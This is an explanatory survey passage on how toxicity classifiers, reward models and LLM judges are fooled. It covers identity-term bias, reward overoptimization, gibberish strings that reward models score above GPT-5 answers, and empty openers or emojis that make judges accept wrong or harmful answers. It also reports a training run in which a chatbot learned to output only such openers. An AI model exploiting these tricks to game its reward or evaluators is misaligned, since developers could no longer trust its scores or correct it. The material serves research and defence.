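The best estimate for a classifier that used only this word would have been 58 percent. The network could in principle have used the context, but Dixon and colleagues point out that the training data contained too few harmless comments with the word for mistakes on them to raise the training loss much.

As a remedy, they added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, nearly all of them harmless, that contained the affected words. They tested it on 77,000 artificial sentences such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___", filled in with different identity terms. AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, rose from 0.952 to 0.960, and performance on ordinary comments barely changed. Adding the same number of random passages instead lowered AUC to 0.946, so the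 improvement came from choosing passages with the affected words, not from the extra text.

Sentences made from templates are simple and repetitive. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *TOXIGEN*, searched for natural ones. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3 harmless sentences about a minority group to imitate, and at each step a beam search ranked the possible next words by

0.5 · log p(word | text so far) + 0.5 · log p(toxic | text including the word)

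The first probability comes from GPT-3 and the second from HateBERT, a toxicity classifier. Suppose one word has a probability of 0.2 and gives a toxicity of 0.1, while another has a probability of 0.05 and gives a toxicity of 0.6. Their totals are −1.96 and −1.75, so the second word scores higher. A word fragment with a probability of 0.0001 scores only −4.61 even if HateBERT gives a toxicity close to 1. GPT-3's probabilities therefore rule out gibberish, and the harmless examples keep the sentence harmless.

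Human judges recruited by Hartvigsen and colleagues rated 92.1 percent of the sentences that the search produced from harmless examples as harmless, compared with 95.2 percent under ordinary sampling. The classifier misjudged 26.4 percent of the sentences from the search (33 of 125) and 16.8 percent of the others (21 of 125), a modest difference. These errors include toxic sentences that the classifier labeled harmless. Some detectors flagged harmless statements such as "child abuse is wrong, racism is wrong, sexism is wrong".

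### Commercial moderation services

Commercial products showed the same failure years after researchers had described it. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five moderation services between March and August 2024. The table gives the share of non-hateful texts that each service flagged in three of the study's collections: generated sentences from TOXIGEN, longer reader comments, and short social media posts.

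| Service | TOXIGEN | Civil Comments | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API (Jigsaw, Google) | 1.2% | 3.3% | 42.3% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 17.1% | 41.1% |
| Amazon | 7.2% | 7.5% | 44.2% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 20.4% | 61.2% |
| Google Cloud | 39.1% | 58.4% | 76.8% |

Perspective had a low rate on TOXIGEN, but it also missed three quarters of the hateful sentences there. By contrast, of 400 TOXIGEN sentences about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google's service labeled 385 toxic.

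To isolate the effect of identity terms, Hartmann and colleagues replaced them with terms for a majority group and kept the rest of each sentence the same. On average, sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher than their counterparts, on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI's service showed the least bias of this kind. The results did not always match the error rates. Google's service flagged many harmless sentences about Muslims, but swapping the identity term made little difference to its scores. The researchers suggest that related words such as "Islam" may have caused the errors.

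They also read 928 of the wrongly flagged texts. Between 6 percent (Perspective) and 27 percent (Microsoft) were neutral sentences in which the identity term seemed to cause the error. Other texts quoted or answered hate speech, or used a reclaimed slur. Between 2 and 13 percent seemed hateful to the readers, so some of the "errors" were mistakes in the benchmark's labels. The figures are from mid-2024, and providers update these services.

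### Word associations or exploitable noise

One explanation for all these failures is that the classifiers learned little more than which words go with each label. Another is that they learned the concept reasonably well but have scattered flaws that a search can find. If word associations cause the failures, one should be able to predict them from the training data and reduce them by changing that data. If scattered flaws cause them, the search should find strings with no visible connection to the label.

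The results on entailment triggers and identity terms fit an explanation based on word associations very well. Wallace and colleagues found working triggers by counting words, and Dixon and colleagues reduced the bias by adding harmless sentences that contained the identity terms. Training data can be very lopsided. In HateXplain, for example, 85 percent of the sentences with the neutral identity terms that Hartmann and colleagues looked up were labeled "hate speech".

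"Zoning tapping fiennes" looks more like noise, as does "u^{b", a trigger that Wallace and colleagues found for a sentiment classifier that reads words character by character. "u^{b" lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1 to 51.5 percent, but the classifier is unlikely to have learned it from film reviews. "Comedy comedy blutarsky" is a mixed case, because Arockiaraj and colleagues list "comedy" among the three most frequent words in positive reviews, after removing very common words. Wallace and colleagues compared their triggers with word counts for entailment and question answering but not for sentiment, so the other words may also work because of rare associations.

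Class impressions don't show which explanation is right, because a word like "captivating" both correlates with positive reviews and expresses a positive opinion. Toxicity examples distinguish the two explanations, because "gay" correlates with the toxic label but isn't an insult in itself. The reduced question "did" fits neither explanation well, and suggests that the classifier has no way to recognize when a text supports no answer.

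Adversarial training, which adds successful attacks to the training data with their correct labels, helps but doesn't remove the problem. Arockiaraj and colleagues alternated between finding new triggers and retraining for 100 rounds. Accuracy on negative reviews with a trigger in front rose from 3 to 49 percent, and accuracy on normal reviews rose slightly, from 82.5 to 83.9 percent. New triggers could still flip about half of the reviews. Because the triggers always came at the beginning, the classifier may partly have learned to discount the first few words instead of learning more about sentiment.

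Fine-tuning on the TOXIGEN sentences had a similarly uneven effect. HateBERT's AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.96 on held-out sentences from the same source, but only from 0.60 to 0.71 and from 0.60 to 0.67 on two collections of human writing. *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos, 2020) found that adversarial training improved detection of deliberately disguised abuse but made classifiers less accurate on ordinary comments.

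## The words and short phrases that reward models score highest

A reward model grades answers to any question, while a sentiment classifier only has to tell praise from complaint. The answer a reward model scores highest for a very broad question should therefore give some idea of what it rewards. Christian and colleagues based their exhaustive search on this idea, using the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

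Anyone could download the ten reward models in the study. In January 2025, nine of them were in the top twenty on RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models, and the tenth was the leading model with 2 billion parameters. The largest of the ten had 27 billion. The developers built them from language models in Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3 families.

### The best and worst single tokens

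Some spelling of "love" scored highest with eight of the ten models. "LIFE" and "freedom" scored highest with the other two. The table compares two models from the same developer's Generalizable Reward Models (GRMs) series, a Gemma-based one with 2 billion parameters and a Llama-based one with 3 billion.

| | Gemma GRM | Llama GRM |
|---|---|---|
| Among the highest | "LOVE" (4.56), "felicity" (4.47), "sonder" (4.22), "Wonder" (4.19), "HOPE" (4.16) | "freedom" (3.36), "LOVE" (3.25), "LIFE" (3.20), "CONNECTION" (2.97), "imagination" (2.84) |
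| Among the lowest | words for rape and murder, "Hitler", racial and other slurs (down to −9.63) | code fragments such as ".assertFalse" (−11.43), but also "jihadists" (−11.06) |

The writer John Koenig coined "sonder" in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as rich as one's own. The Gemma GRM also scores "miraculous" slightly above "miracle", although only the noun properly answers the question.

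A larger Llama GRM scored "LOVE" highest, followed by a control token that marks the end of a text. Its top twenty also included "InterruptedException", the name of an error in the Java programming language. A Llama-based model from the company Skywork had "disputed", "Depends" and "Unsure" in its top twenty, which are sensible replies to a question with no agreed answer.

Christian and colleagues suggest that the violent words at the bottom of the Gemma list reflect training for harmlessness, and that the code at the bottom of the Llama list reflects training for helpfulness. But according to a follow-up study by Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, the developer used the same preference data for both models. Different training goals are therefore unlikely to explain the contrast.

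### Words for groups of people

Ordinary words for minority groups also scored very low. In the Llama GRM, "homosexuals" ranked second from last among about 128,000 tokens. Christian and colleagues suspect the same cause as in toxicity classifiers, namely that such words appear disproportionately in the answers that people rejected. They call the effect linguistic erasure, because a chatbot that learns from these scores may avoid mentioning the groups.

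The researchers also asked the opposite question, for the "worst thing ever", and added up each token's scores on the two questions. In the Gemma GRM, 14 of the 20 tokens with the lowest totals were names of groups. "Jews" had the lowest total, but "Whites" and "Germans" were on the list too. A model that had learned contempt for a group would probably give the group's name a high score as the worst thing ever. Low scores on both questions look more like a penalty for any mention of groups. That penalty is appropriate for the "worst" question, but it can do harm elsewhere.

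*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a test of a reward model on full answers. The researchers paired each answer with two prompts that differed only in a person's race or gender, and the model scored it about 0.24 points higher on average under the white or male prompt. This difference alone may not affect a chatbot, because training usually compares answers to the same prompt. Answers also earned an extra 0.09 points (race) or 0.15 points (gender) when paired with the prompt a language model had written them for. This smaller effect matters more, because training on these scores would reward a chatbot for tailoring its answers to a person's race or gender.

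### Skew, framing and frequent words

Most tokens are bad answers to the "greatest thing" question, and a few are very good ones. A statistic called skewness measures this lopsidedness:

skewness = average of ((score − mean) / standard deviation)³

Cubing keeps the sign and magnifies large deviations, so a long tail of high scores makes the result positive. It was positive for all ten models, ranging from 0.07 to 1.76. In the Gemma GRM, "LOVE" is about 7 standard deviations above the mean, while the lowest token is about 3 below it. Christian and colleagues note that this asymmetry may suit a reward model's purpose, since training pushes a chatbot toward high scores, where fine distinctions matter most.

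The researchers also used a list of words that experts had rated from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). For the "greatest thing", scores in eight of the ten models depended more strongly on the rating among positive words than among negative ones. For the "worst thing", scores depended more strongly on the rating among negative words, but in only five models. The researchers compare this to a framing effect in people, who pay more attention to a trip's attractions when asked which trip they prefer and to its drawbacks when asked which to cancel.

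A simpler explanation is that "dull" and "horrible" are about equally wrong as answers to what the greatest thing ever is, so a model has little reason to score them differently. Either way, the practical worry is that reward models may be less sensitive to differences among bad answers, which matter for safety. Christian and colleagues suspect that they are, because raters normally pick the better of two answers rather than the worse.

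The models' scores on the two questions are also not exact opposites. Many tokens score badly on both, and a few, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible", score well on both.

Frequent English words tended to score higher than rare ones in all ten models when the question asked for the "best" thing, in eight when it asked for the "greatest" and in seven when it asked for the "worst". Positive words are more common in English, so the researchers repeated the analysis while controlling for sentiment. The tendency was then significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". Most of the apparent effect of word frequency on the "best" question may therefore be due to sentiment.

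The researchers compare the remainder to the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like what they have often seen. They suspect the remainder comes from the underlying language model, which learned to give common words high probabilities. The preference data could also contribute. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites 2025 research showing that people favour familiar text when making comparisons, a tendency known as typicality bias.

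### Comparison with human rankings

For a human baseline, Christian and colleagues turned to EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two items from Wikipedia and asks "Which do you rank higher?" The site combines the votes into a ranking with the Elo system from chess. The researchers collected 1.8 million votes by 12,515 users on about 7,500 items. They then had each reward model score the same items as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" and measured agreement with Kendall's τ (tau):

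τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The average τ was 0.29 between a model and the human ranking, and 0.55 between two models. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.29 means that two rankings agree on about 65 percent of pairs, and 0.55 means about 78 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance. The models agree more with each other than with people, but their rankings still differ considerably. Five of them ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and another chose the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

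| Item | Rank among people | Average rank among models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Gravity | 7 | 320 |
| Computer | 95.5 | 1,352.5 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

Compared with people, the models favoured feelings and ideals over nature and technology. Agreement was especially weak among the 100 items that people ranked lowest (τ = 0.08). People ranked "The Holocaust" last, but most models ranked it substantially higher.

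EloEverything is a rough baseline. Its users are volunteers who probably don't represent the wider population, and they see pictures, which the models are not given. "Evolution" appeared in 3,195 comparisons, but the rapper Mac Miller in only six. The questions also differ, so someone may rank gravity above kindness because it is more important, without thinking it is the greatest thing ever. All ten models were given the same question, which could explain part of the gap between 0.29 and 0.55.

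There is also no single human ranking for a model to match. Elle found in *Reward Model Perspectives* that reward models are poorly aligned with several demographic groups. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* that analysing a single score cannot separate the values people share from those on which they differ. They propose learning a common set of weights plus a separate adjustment for each user.

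### Values inherited from the pretrained model

The two small GRMs score love and freedom differently, even though they share a developer and preference data. They are built on different language models, but the 2025 study found only weak evidence that the base model matters in general. Reward models with the same base model tended to rank tokens alike, but most of that effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for RewardBench rank.

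The follow-up by Christian and colleagues used the same ten reward models, 54 versions of the question (half about the best thing and half about the worst), and a psychology dictionary that sorts words into agency (individual goals, as in "freedom" and "success") and communion (relationships, as in "love" and "family"). On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative questions, as expected if the scores reflect values and not just a bias toward certain words. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. The ten highest-scoring tokens in Gemma-based models included an average of five communion words and no agency words. For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

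A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less clear results. Gemma-based models ranked words for loyalty and sanctity higher whether the question was about the best thing or the worst, which looks more like a general preference for those words than a moral judgment.

The researchers then examined the language models themselves. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B showed the same split in the probabilities they gave to agency and communion words, both before and after their developers trained them to follow instructions. To search the whole vocabulary for differences, the researchers relied on a result about RLHF. If training raises a reward r while penalizing drift from the original model, the ideal outcome is

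new probability ∝ old probability · e^(β·r)

where β sets how strongly the reward counts. Apart from a scale factor and a constant, the reward therefore equals log(new / old). By this logic, one can treat any two language models as "before" and "after" and work out which reward would turn one into the other. The raw log ratio gives huge values to tokens that neither model would ever write, so the researchers weighted it by the average probability:

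score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

Here p is the token's probability in Gemma and q is its probability in Llama. A word that rises from 10 to 50 percent scores 0.3 × 1.61, or 0.48. A junk token that rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a log ratio of 6.9 but a score of only 0.000003.

For the two small instruction-trained models, "Freedom" scored highest among more than 85,000 shared tokens. "Love" scored second lowest, above only the pair of asterisks that opens bold text. Across 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models with up to 70 billion parameters, "Freedom" always scored above "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size.

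### Whether more preference data removes the difference

The ten public reward models also differ in other ways, so these comparisons don't show how much of the difference survives training on human preferences. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from the same small Llama and Gemma models with identical settings. They trained one set on about 77,000 preference comparisons published by Skywork, and the others on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 from a separate collection. They saved each model every 1,000 training steps and scored its whole vocabulary again.

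With the Skywork data, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first 4,000 steps. The Gemma-based model came to favour agency words such as "choice", and the Llama-based model communion words such as "families". The rankings settled after about a third of the training, but a gap remained. The source of the data made little difference, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to largely offset the difference between Llama and Gemma.

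Two further results suggest that more data does not always remove the gap. A reward model based on Qwen, a Chinese language model, favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and still differed from the Llama-based model after 106,000 comparisons. The GRMs still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may preserve its values too. The contrast between "LOVE" and "freedom" in the first table may therefore be sharper than it would be between ordinary reward models.

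Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, reached a similar conclusion by tracking how language models balance competing values during training. They found that the base model and its pretraining data had more lasting effects than the feedback data or the training method.

If values come partly from pretraining, a top answer of "love" is weaker evidence that a reward model has learned from human judgments. The 2025 study found that "Love" is also the most likely answer to the question for several ordinary Gemma chat models. But "Pizza" and "Chocolate" ranked high in some of the base models and not in the reward models, so later training seems to have changed the list.

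A reward model trained on preference data can still give its highest score to an answer that makes little sense. When the researchers trained the Qwen-based model on the Skywork data, its highest-scoring answer was "ERCHANTABILITY", a piece of the word "merchantability", which is common in software licences. The next four were "Create", "Learning", "help" and "Creators".

### Longer answers and linguistic superstimuli

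One-word answers leave out most of what a reward model evaluates. Developers train these models on whole answers, where context determines whether a word like "sex" is appropriate. A single word also can't show how a model scores honesty against kindness, or a correct answer against a pleasant one. The follow-up used 54 prompts, but they are all versions of the same question.

Christian and colleagues therefore used greedy token-swap search to find longer answers that the Gemma GRM scores highly. Starting from a row of x's, they found "** LOVE **", which scored 9.0, compared with 4.6 for "LOVE" alone. Double asterisks mark bold text in Markdown, the formatting code that chatbots use. Another short search found "** LIFE.", which scored 9.4, although "LIFE" was not among the top twenty single tokens.

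Such symbols commonly raise reward models' scores. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists bold text and exclamation marks among the features that can raise scores regardless of content. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that surface features, such as length and jargon, had an average correlation of 0.36 with trained models' preferences but −0.12 with human preferences. The Gemma GRM's base model may also have contributed to its high scores for these symbols, since Gemma's chat models often begin an answer with bold text.

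For 19-token answers, the researchers dropped "in one word" and asked "What is the best thing ever?" The best result scored 9.7:

"Ultimate answer & undervalued: ** authentic Love.** Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!"

The string is ungrammatical but on topic, and it resembles a chatbot's answer reduced to its most rewarding parts. It introduces an answer, puts it in bold, adds reassurance and ends with a friendly exclamation. For the "worst thing ever", one search began with a sentence saying that the matter is subjective. Another began with x's and ended with "This famous response WINS!", which praises the answer instead of giving one. The researchers also searched for the lowest score, starting from a list of the model's highest-scoring words ("LOVE felicity love" and so on), and found a string of code fragments that scored −16.3.

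Christian and colleagues call such strings linguistic "superstimuli". In animal behaviour, a superstimulus is an exaggerated version of a natural signal that provokes a stronger response than the signal itself, as when a bird prefers an oversized artificial egg to its own. They compare the strings to images that others have optimized to see what a vision network responds to. The term fits "** LOVE **" well, because that string is a suitable answer in capitals and bold, but it fits less well where the search has found a feature that was never part of a good answer, such as the claim to be a famous response.

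These longer results come from a few searches on one small reward model. The researchers did not test whether the framing effects or the comparison with human rankings hold for longer answers. The 19-token string, which answered a slightly different question, scored only 0.2 points higher than "** LIFE." despite having many more tokens, so the search may have stopped well short of the maximum.

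## Gibberish that reward models score above good answers

Years before anyone searched for gibberish on purpose, researchers had noticed that training a language model too hard against a reward model makes its writing worse. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts, with different penalties for drifting from the original model, and had people compare the results with summaries written by humans. A little optimization improved the summaries, but more made them worse, and eventually a higher score from the reward model went with a lower rating from people.

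The most heavily optimized model wrote much the same complaint about every post. One summary begins "employee stubbornly postponees replacement citing personal reasons", and another "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair". The misspellings "thoghtwise" and "pls halp" recur. Stiennon and colleagues note that these summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts, so they are not gibberish. Quality also eventually fell when the researchers optimized summaries for ROUGE, an older measure that counts words shared with a reference summary, and it peaked sooner and at a lower level than with the reward model.

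### How quality rises and then falls

Human ratings are expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a large "gold" reward model. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimized answers for the proxy's score and measured how the gold score changed.

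They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the answers that the optimized model writes. If that model is ten times as likely as the original to write each of its answers, the KL divergence is log 10, or 2.3. The researchers used reinforcement learning and also a simpler method called best-of-n, in which a program samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the results:

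best-of-n: gold score = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β the later decline. For best-of-n with made-up values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to its starting level when d is 5. Reaching the peak takes about 1,400 sampled answers per prompt, but losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each step starts from the model that the previous step produced.

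Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score fell less. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A KL penalty, which lowers the score as the model's probabilities move away from the original model's, worked like stopping early. It limited how far the model moved from the original but did not improve the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

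Random error in the proxy can't explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of the true score and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer 2 points above average on the proxy then has an expected true score 1 point above average, so answers with higher proxy scores are still better on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

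Some training methods use the human comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve fits these methods too, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length didn't solve overoptimization and may have made it worse.

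Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M, and the allowed KL divergence, K:

achievable gain ≈ constant · √(the smaller of log M and K)

They tested how the formula depends on data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). The square root of log M fit the peak gold scores closely, although log M fit about as well for the smallest proxies. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6, so collecting more data helps slowly. The formula also implies that developers should increase how far they let a model drift only in proportion to log M.

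### Searching outside natural language

All these experiments started from a model that writes sentences, and light optimization keeps its output close to that starting point. Zhang and colleagues removed this limit by replacing the tokens before the reward model scored them. Besides using the fixed shuffle described earlier, they had a Qwen model write the answer, then looked up its token numbers in the vocabulary of a Llama-based reward model, where the same numbers stand for different tokens.

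The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Zhang and colleagues trained on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and tested on 100 others, with eight answers to each. They repeated the experiment on a Qwen-based reward model from the same series, this time using a Llama model to write the answers for the swapped vocabulary.

| Text | Llama-based: mean score | Llama-based: beats GPT-5 | Qwen-based: mean score | Qwen-based: beats GPT-5 |
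|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | | +8.12 | |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Optimized, swapped vocabulary | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Optimized, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the average scores of +43.78 for the gibberish and +17.48 for GPT-5's answer would correspond to odds of about 260 billion to one that people would prefer the gibberish. The failures against the Qwen-based model were concentrated in a few prompts. With the shuffled vocabulary, 57 of the 800 strings scored no higher than GPT-5's answer, and 48 of those belonged to six prompts.

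One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The optimized answer repeats "Enumeration", "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among scraps of several languages. It scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. Another optimized answer, on the worst thing about being a graduate student, repeats the Czech word "všechno" ("everything") and a reserved placeholder token from Llama's vocabulary. The placeholder may appear so often partly because Qwen's vocabulary is larger than Llama's, and the program replaced every token number that was too high with the last entry in Llama's list.

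Zhang and colleagues showed that a reward model can rank first on a benchmark of ordinary answers and still give very high scores to meaningless text. Their comparison doesn't show that gibberish scores higher than any sensible text could, because GPT-5 did not write its answers to score highly on this reward model. They could have tested this by running the same training without changing the tokens.

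Ordinary training with a KL penalty is unlikely to lead a chatbot to such strings. If the original model gave each token of a 2,048-token string a probability of 1 in 100, which is high for gibberish, a model that always wrote that string would have a KL divergence from the original of about 9,400, compared with 250 for the model that wrote "pls halp".

### Random tokens and shortened strings

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models give high scores to anything strange. The random strings in the table scored far below GPT-5's answers. Shuffled text from before training scored even lower, averaging −18.15, and only 1.1 percent of it beat GPT-5. Gibberish can therefore score very low or very high, and the high scores come from particular patterns that the search found. Those patterns are still nothing like the answers that reward models learn from, so unfamiliar input remains part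 of the explanation.

The researchers also truncated the swapped-vocabulary strings at intervals of 256 tokens and scored each piece. On average, the shortest pieces had negative scores and longer ones had modest positive scores. The average was about +7 at 1,792 tokens, well below GPT-5's, and above +30 at the full 2,048.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the high score depends on length, but the position of the tokens could also explain the jump. Reward models usually compute the score at the last token, so the final 256 tokens may contain a pattern that works by itself. Training also rewarded the program only for the complete answer's score, so it did not push the program to make shorter pieces score well. Scoring the last 256 tokens alone, or moving them to the front, would help separate these explanations.

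### Readable answers that fool reward models

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, had already used reinforcement learning to find bad answers with good scores, without changing any tokens. Their method needs a second reward model for comparison. As long as an answer scores above average on the target, training maximizes

target's score − λ · second model's score

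The researchers set λ between 8 and 12, so the optimization mainly favors answers that the second model scores very low. It produces bad answers that the target wrongly accepts, though their scores may be far below the highest the target can give.

The weaknesses differed from model to model. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt. A 70-billion-parameter model from Nvidia gave them to long texts with nonsense in the middle, and a 340-billion-parameter one to text without punctuation. Human judges confirmed that the attack had worked in 100, 83 and 79 percent of cases, in that order. Simply training for three times the number of steps that gave the best results worked in only 18 to 24 percent of cases. In a separate experiment with a gold model, such overtraining mostly produced good answers with quirks, such as too much formatting.

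To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each with an ordinary answer marked as better than an attack. They retrained the model from scratch, attacked it again and repeated the process. After two rounds their attack no longer worked. Chatbots trained on the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps, although their best quality rose only slightly in the test with a gold model. The procedure took about three times as much computing as ordinary RLHF. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar. The repair clearly protects against the attack that produced the examples, but Zhang and colleagues leave adversarial training on their own strings to future work.

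*HARVE* attempts a cheaper repair that changes only the weights w in the final step, score = w · h + b. *HARVE* (2026) describes how to find directions in the model's internal state that go with known tricks, using pairs in which the reward model prefers the worse answer. If u is one such direction, with length 1, the new weights are

w′ = w − (w · u) u

Moving the internal state along u then no longer changes the score. The edit covers only the directions found from known tricks, so a new kind of gibberish could still score well by moving the state in another direction.

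### Short phrases that win over model judges

Developers also use ordinary language models as judges. In one common setup, the judge sees a question, a reference solution and a chatbot's answer, and replies yes or no. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a weakness in such judges that they discovered when a training run collapsed. The chatbot stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking as correct.

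The researchers then tried ten empty answers, including a blank space and a colon, on five sets of questions. The table shows how often judges accepted them. The commercial models date from 2024 and 2025.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
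| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with truncated answers added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

GPT-4o's worst case was "Let's solve this problem step by step." on grade-school arithmetic, and Claude's was a blank space on high-school mathematics.

For the repair in the last row, Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 solutions down to their first sentences, labeled them as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. They made sure that none of the truncated solutions matched the phrases in the test. The ordinary examples alone cut the average from 12.6 percent for the untrained 7B model to 1.1 percent. Adding the truncated solutions removed nearly all the rest, and the judge agreed with people about as often as before.

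Other remedies were less reliable. Having the judge reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five attempts lowered the average for the 72B Qwen model to 50.9 percent, but raised it for the 7B model to 40.4 percent. Larger judges were often easier to fool than medium-sized ones. Leaving the question out of the prompt, so that the judge could only compare the answer with the reference, reduced the 72B model's errors on arithmetic from 87.6 percent to zero, but its errors on open-ended questions fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent.

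Blocking a list of known phrases would not be enough, since similar ones also work. GPT-4o accepted "mental process" as the answer to 16.1 percent of the arithmetic problems. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes another trick, in which a chatbot adds cheerful emojis to a harmful answer, making a safety judge more likely to rate it harmless.

Newer judges can still be fooled. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that a specially trained judge assessed 95 percent of ordinary answers correctly but accepted 18 percent of adversarial ones. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tested two models that score the steps of a solution, and found that rephrasing or padding a solution hardly changed their scores. But one of them, a Qwen model, often gave high scores to solutions that answered a different question.

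### Why the short winners make sense and the long ones do not

"Love", "life" and "freedom" were the best one-token answers in the earlier study, and even its best 19-token answer was on topic. Length alone may not explain the contrast with Zhang's gibberish, because the two studies also differ in other ways.

| | Christian and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 to 19 tokens | up to 2,048 tokens |
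| Search | every single token, then a few token-swap searches | reinforcement learning on 10,000 prompts |
| Starting point | a row of x's or a readable answer | gibberish |
| Reward model for longer answers | 2 billion parameters, Gemma-based | 8 billion parameters, Llama- and Qwen-based |

A weak search could explain the 19-token result, but not the one-token results, which come from an exhaustive search. Length probably matters too, because there are about 10^10,460 possible strings of 2,048 tokens, which leaves far more room for accidental patterns that score well. The shortened strings fit this explanation but don't prove it, since the search didn't optimize their scores at that length.

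The starting point could matter just as much. Zhang and colleagues designed their search to stay outside natural language, so it would have missed any readable text that scored even higher. The choice of reward model is probably not the whole explanation, because Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, is also one of the ten models whose best single token was a sensible word.

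To settle the question, researchers would have to use the same reward model and prompts and change one factor at a time. They could search for answers of 1, 5, 20, 100, 500 and 2,048 tokens, scoring the same number of candidates at each length. They would repeat each search several times from each of three starting points: a good answer, a row of x's and random tokens. People who don't know the scores would judge whether the highest-scoring results answer the prompts.

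If length is the main cause, gibberish should outscore sensible answers beyond a certain length, wherever the search starts. If the starting point is the main cause, searches that begin with a good answer should end in readable text, and those that begin with random tokens should not. Repeating the 20-token searches with a hundred times as many candidates would show whether on-topic text still scores highest in a stronger search. The researchers could then repeat everything on a second reward model. A smaller first step would be to limit Zhang's method to 19 tokens and try it on the small Gemma-based model that produced "authentic Love".

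## Text generation steered by a classifier

A language model can also write the text while a classifier only adjusts its choices. Researchers call this guided generation and mostly use it to control a text's tone or topic or to keep it free of abuse. They can set how strongly the classifier affects those choices, so the output can range from ordinary writing to text that purely maximizes the classifier's score.

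### The guidance formula

Suppose a language model gives a text x the probability p(x), and a classifier gives it the probability c(x) of having some attribute, such as a positive tone. Guided generation aims to produce each text with

probability of x ∝ p(x) · c(x)^g

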